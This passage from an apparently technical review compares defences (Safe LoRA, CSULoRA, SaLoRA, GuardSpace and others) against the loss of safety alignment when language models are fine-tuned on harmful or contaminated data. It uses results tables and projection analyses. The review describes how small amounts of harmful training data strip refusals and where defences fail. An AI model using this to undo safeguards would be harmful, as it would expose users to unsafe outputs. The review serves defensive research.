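| LoRA | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.31 | 81.21 | 50.19 | 86.77 |
| SaLoRA | 40.58 | 81.59 | 54.62 | 85.00 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

CSULoRA is the only method in the table that made both models safe. It did not lower Gemma's task performance, but it lowered Llama's by 3.8 points, which is 40% of the gain from fine-tuning.

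It is less clear that the method's effect comes from the four blocks. The paper contains no run that shrinks the whole update by one common factor, so the method may work only because it makes the update smaller. The ASR figures also rest on keyword matching alone. The team used contaminated data because they found that harmless data affected safety inconsistently, so there are no results for ordinary customers whose data is clean.

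### Do alignment directions carry safety?

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA assume that the alignment matrix identifies directions responsible for safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five aligned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper lists Safe LoRA and SaLoRA among the methods that rely on the assumption.

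They trained each model in three ways, changing all the weights rather than using LoRA:

- **The useful update** came from 20,000 harmless maths problems.
- **The harmful update** came from 4,000 unsafe answers in BeaverTails.
- **The contaminated update** came from a mixture of 80% maths and 20% unsafe answers.

The team then built the projector $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$, where the columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions of the alignment matrix. The parallel projection, $P_k\Delta W$, keeps only the part of an update $\Delta W$ that lies along those directions, and the orthogonal projection, $(I-P_k)\Delta W$, keeps the rest. As controls, they repeated everything with $k$ directions drawn at random from the alignment matrix and with directions from a matrix of random numbers. If the strongest alignment directions were specific to safety, harmful and useful updates should behave differently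 when projected onto them.

The share of an update's squared length that remained after the parallel projection grew in step with the number of directions kept. This share was about the same for harmful and useful updates, and for alignment and random directions. The effects on behaviour, however, differed between alignment and random directions. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. In each cell, the first figure is for the strongest alignment directions and the second is for directions from a random matrix.

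| Directions kept | GSM8K accuracy, useful update (%) | Harmfulness score, harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 24 / 23 | 2.34 / 1.91 |
| 50% | 26 / 25 | 2.61 / 2.15 |
| 75% | 28 / 28 | 2.90 / 2.57 |
| 99% | 29 / 28 | 3.15 / 3.03 |
| All (no projection) | 30 | 3.41 |

The strongest alignment directions accounted for more of what the model had learned than random directions did, whether it had learned maths or harmful behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

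The Llama 2 results are even less favourable to Safe LoRA. With a quarter of the alignment directions, the model showed 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. The difference in accuracy was much smaller. Safe LoRA favours the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions, but a harmful update may well lie along them too, because one way to undo alignment is to reverse the change that produced it.

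However, small differences in the table mean little. Removing only 1% of random directions lowered the harmfulness score from 3.41 to 3.03, a drop that is hard to explain by the removal alone.

The contaminated update is the more realistic case, since a defence would have to remove the harm and keep the maths ability. Removing the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and accuracy. Accuracy fell faster than with random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The paper's table for this experiment seems to show the parallel projection instead, because its figures approach those of the full update as the number of directions grows, but they support the same conclusion. With half the directions, Llama 2 had an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness score of 2.15 for both alignment and random-matrix directions.

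Before projection, the contaminated Llama 2 model had 30% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 3.08. Keeping half the directions preserved half the accuracy gain but only about a third of the added harm, and random directions did as well as alignment ones. A defence can therefore look selective when it merely discards part of the update. The trade-off was worse in Qwen2.5-7B, where random directions preserved about a seventh of the accuracy gain and a quarter of the added harm.

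### Overlap between updates

It remained possible that safety occupied some other set of directions. The team therefore compared the main directions of different updates with one another. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the main directions of two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 when one set contains the other. A shared safety subspace should show up as a large overlap between the alignment update and the harmful one, since both act on safety. But in every model and layer, some other pair of updates overlapped more than those two did. In the team's main comparison, the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates.

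This part of the evidence is weaker than the projection tests. The useful and harmful updates both came from short runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. The useful and harmful updates might overlap more for that reason alone.

The team also repeated its experiments with base models that it had tuned for safety itself. It tuned them on answers that BeaverTails labels safe, which are a poor source of refusals. The resulting Llama 2 model scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version, so it had little safety for a subspace to contain. The team ran a better check on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and got the same results.

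Ponkshe's team used full fine-tuning and ordinary projectors, and in most tests projected every layer at once, whereas Safe LoRA edits low-rank updates in selected layers, with a formula that also rescales them. When the team projected single layers of one Qwen model, they found no layer that separated safety from learning, but they did not select layers by similarity as Safe LoRA does. They also measured harmfulness only after training on data that contained harmful examples. Their objection undermines the explanation that projection works by keeping the safe part of an update, but because of these differences it doesn't refute Safe LoRA's reported safety gains on harmless data.

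### Orthogonal safety patches

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three aligned models with LoRA on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, and no other data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ASR on the WildJailbreak test fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data cut MMLU accuracy to 9.3%. Models trained this way often refused harmless instructions.

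To explain the difference, they compared the eight main input directions of the safety update, $V_\Delta$, with those of the original weights, $V_0$. The largest entry of $V_\Delta^\top V_0$ was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model uses for its other abilities.

Most updates unrelated to the original weights would also score below 0.1 and look nearly orthogonal by this measure. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a similarity of about 0.016, and the largest of the 64 similarities between two random sets of eight directions would be about 0.04. The team's comparison with other LoRA updates is more informative, since training on finance or programming gave higher similarities than training on refusals and did more damage to general ability.

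The two papers measure different things. Mou's team compared a safety update with the existing weights to see whether refusals can be added without disturbing other abilities. Ponkshe's team compared alignment with later training to see whether the harmful part of a later update can be removed without losing the useful part. Both could be right, because a safety patch may avoid the directions that the original model uses most, and a customer's fine-tuning may still change the weights in the directions that the patch uses. Safe LoRA depends on the answer to the second question, and Mou's team did not fine-tune its patched models on a customer's task.

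### Null-space methods

A related group of methods protects the model's behaviour on particular inputs instead of looking for safe directions in the weights. GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced, runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs $X$ that reach each layer. From these it computes

$$C = XX^\top = Q\Lambda Q^\top,$$

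where the columns of $Q$ are directions and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ gives the strength of the harmful prompts' activity in each. Let $\hat Q$ contain only the directions with zero strength. The projector $P = \hat Q\hat Q^\top$ then removes everything that the harmful prompts activate, so $PX = 0$. During training, GuardSpace uses $BAP$ as the update in place of LoRA's usual product $BA$. Since $BAPX = 0$, the update cannot change the layer's response to those prompts, whatever the customer's data teaches it.

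The guarantee is exact only for the recorded prompts. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than most layers of Llama 2 have input dimensions, leaving few directions with a strength of exactly zero. In practice, the method presumably treats very small values as zero too. A second component starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

The GuardSpace experiments on Llama 2 and GSM8K include a clean training set as well as contaminated ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes AsFT, another training-time method, as keeping each update step in line with the safety subspace. The Lisa figures are for the version that starts from the aligned model.

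| Method | Clean data, harmful answers (%) | Clean data, accuracy (%) | 10% harmful data, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 | 56.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixing | 5.2 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Lisa | 14.4 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 26.0 | 3.6 |

The original model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the prompts. On clean data, Safe LoRA's figures match plain LoRA's exactly, so its threshold probably selected no layers. AsFT and GuardSpace prevented almost all the damage. On harmless data, Lisa again made the model less safe than fine-tuning with no defence did.

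With 10% harmful data, removing GuardSpace's projector raised the share of harmful answers from 3.6% to 52%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. With only 120 prompts for the projector, the share of harmful answers was 24.8%, but it levelled off at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

GuardSpace's success is also compatible with the findings of Ponkshe's team. They found overlap between the directions that harmful and useful prompts activate most, whereas GuardSpace needs only enough directions that harmful prompts barely activate and the customer's task can use. Llama 2 evidently had enough of them for GSM8K. Gemma 2 9B scored 70.2% with GuardSpace and 77.2% without fine-tuning, but plain LoRA lowered its accuracy just as much. The experiments did not measure over-refusal. Unlike Safe LoRA, GuardSpace has to be in place before training starts.

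### SaLoRA on harmless data

SaLoRA works on a similar principle, restricting LoRA updates to change the model's activations on safety prompts as little as possible. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune two small aligned models for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples. They repeated the test with 250 harmful AdvBench examples in the data, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

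| Model | Before (%) | Clean data, LoRA / SaLoRA (%) | 5% harmful data, LoRA / SaLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82 | 95 / 99 | 4 / 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100 | 99 / 99 | 6 / 12 |

Fine-tuning on the clean data with plain LoRA did almost no damage to refusals. Llama refused more requests afterward, and Qwen refused one fewer. SaLoRA's 99% is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects refusals.

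The rise in Llama's refusals is surprising, since fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in every conventional model that Cao and colleagues tested. The short training run and the way refusals were measured may both have contributed. Marchenko Breneur's team found that the same Llama model failed to refuse only 2.69% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning, far fewer than the 18% in this test. If the survey's judge missed some of the wording Llama used to refuse before fine-tuning, part of the measured rise could come from a change in wording.

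With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA helped a little, but both models still answered more than 80% of the requests. The survey also reports a much harder test without harmful data, in which the two models were trained on ten everyday questions until they overfitted, first with one set of answers and then with another. Refusals fell from 74% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 22% in Qwen. Data that do this much damage would test a defence for benign fine-tuning far better than the 5,000 Alpaca examples, which did no damage.
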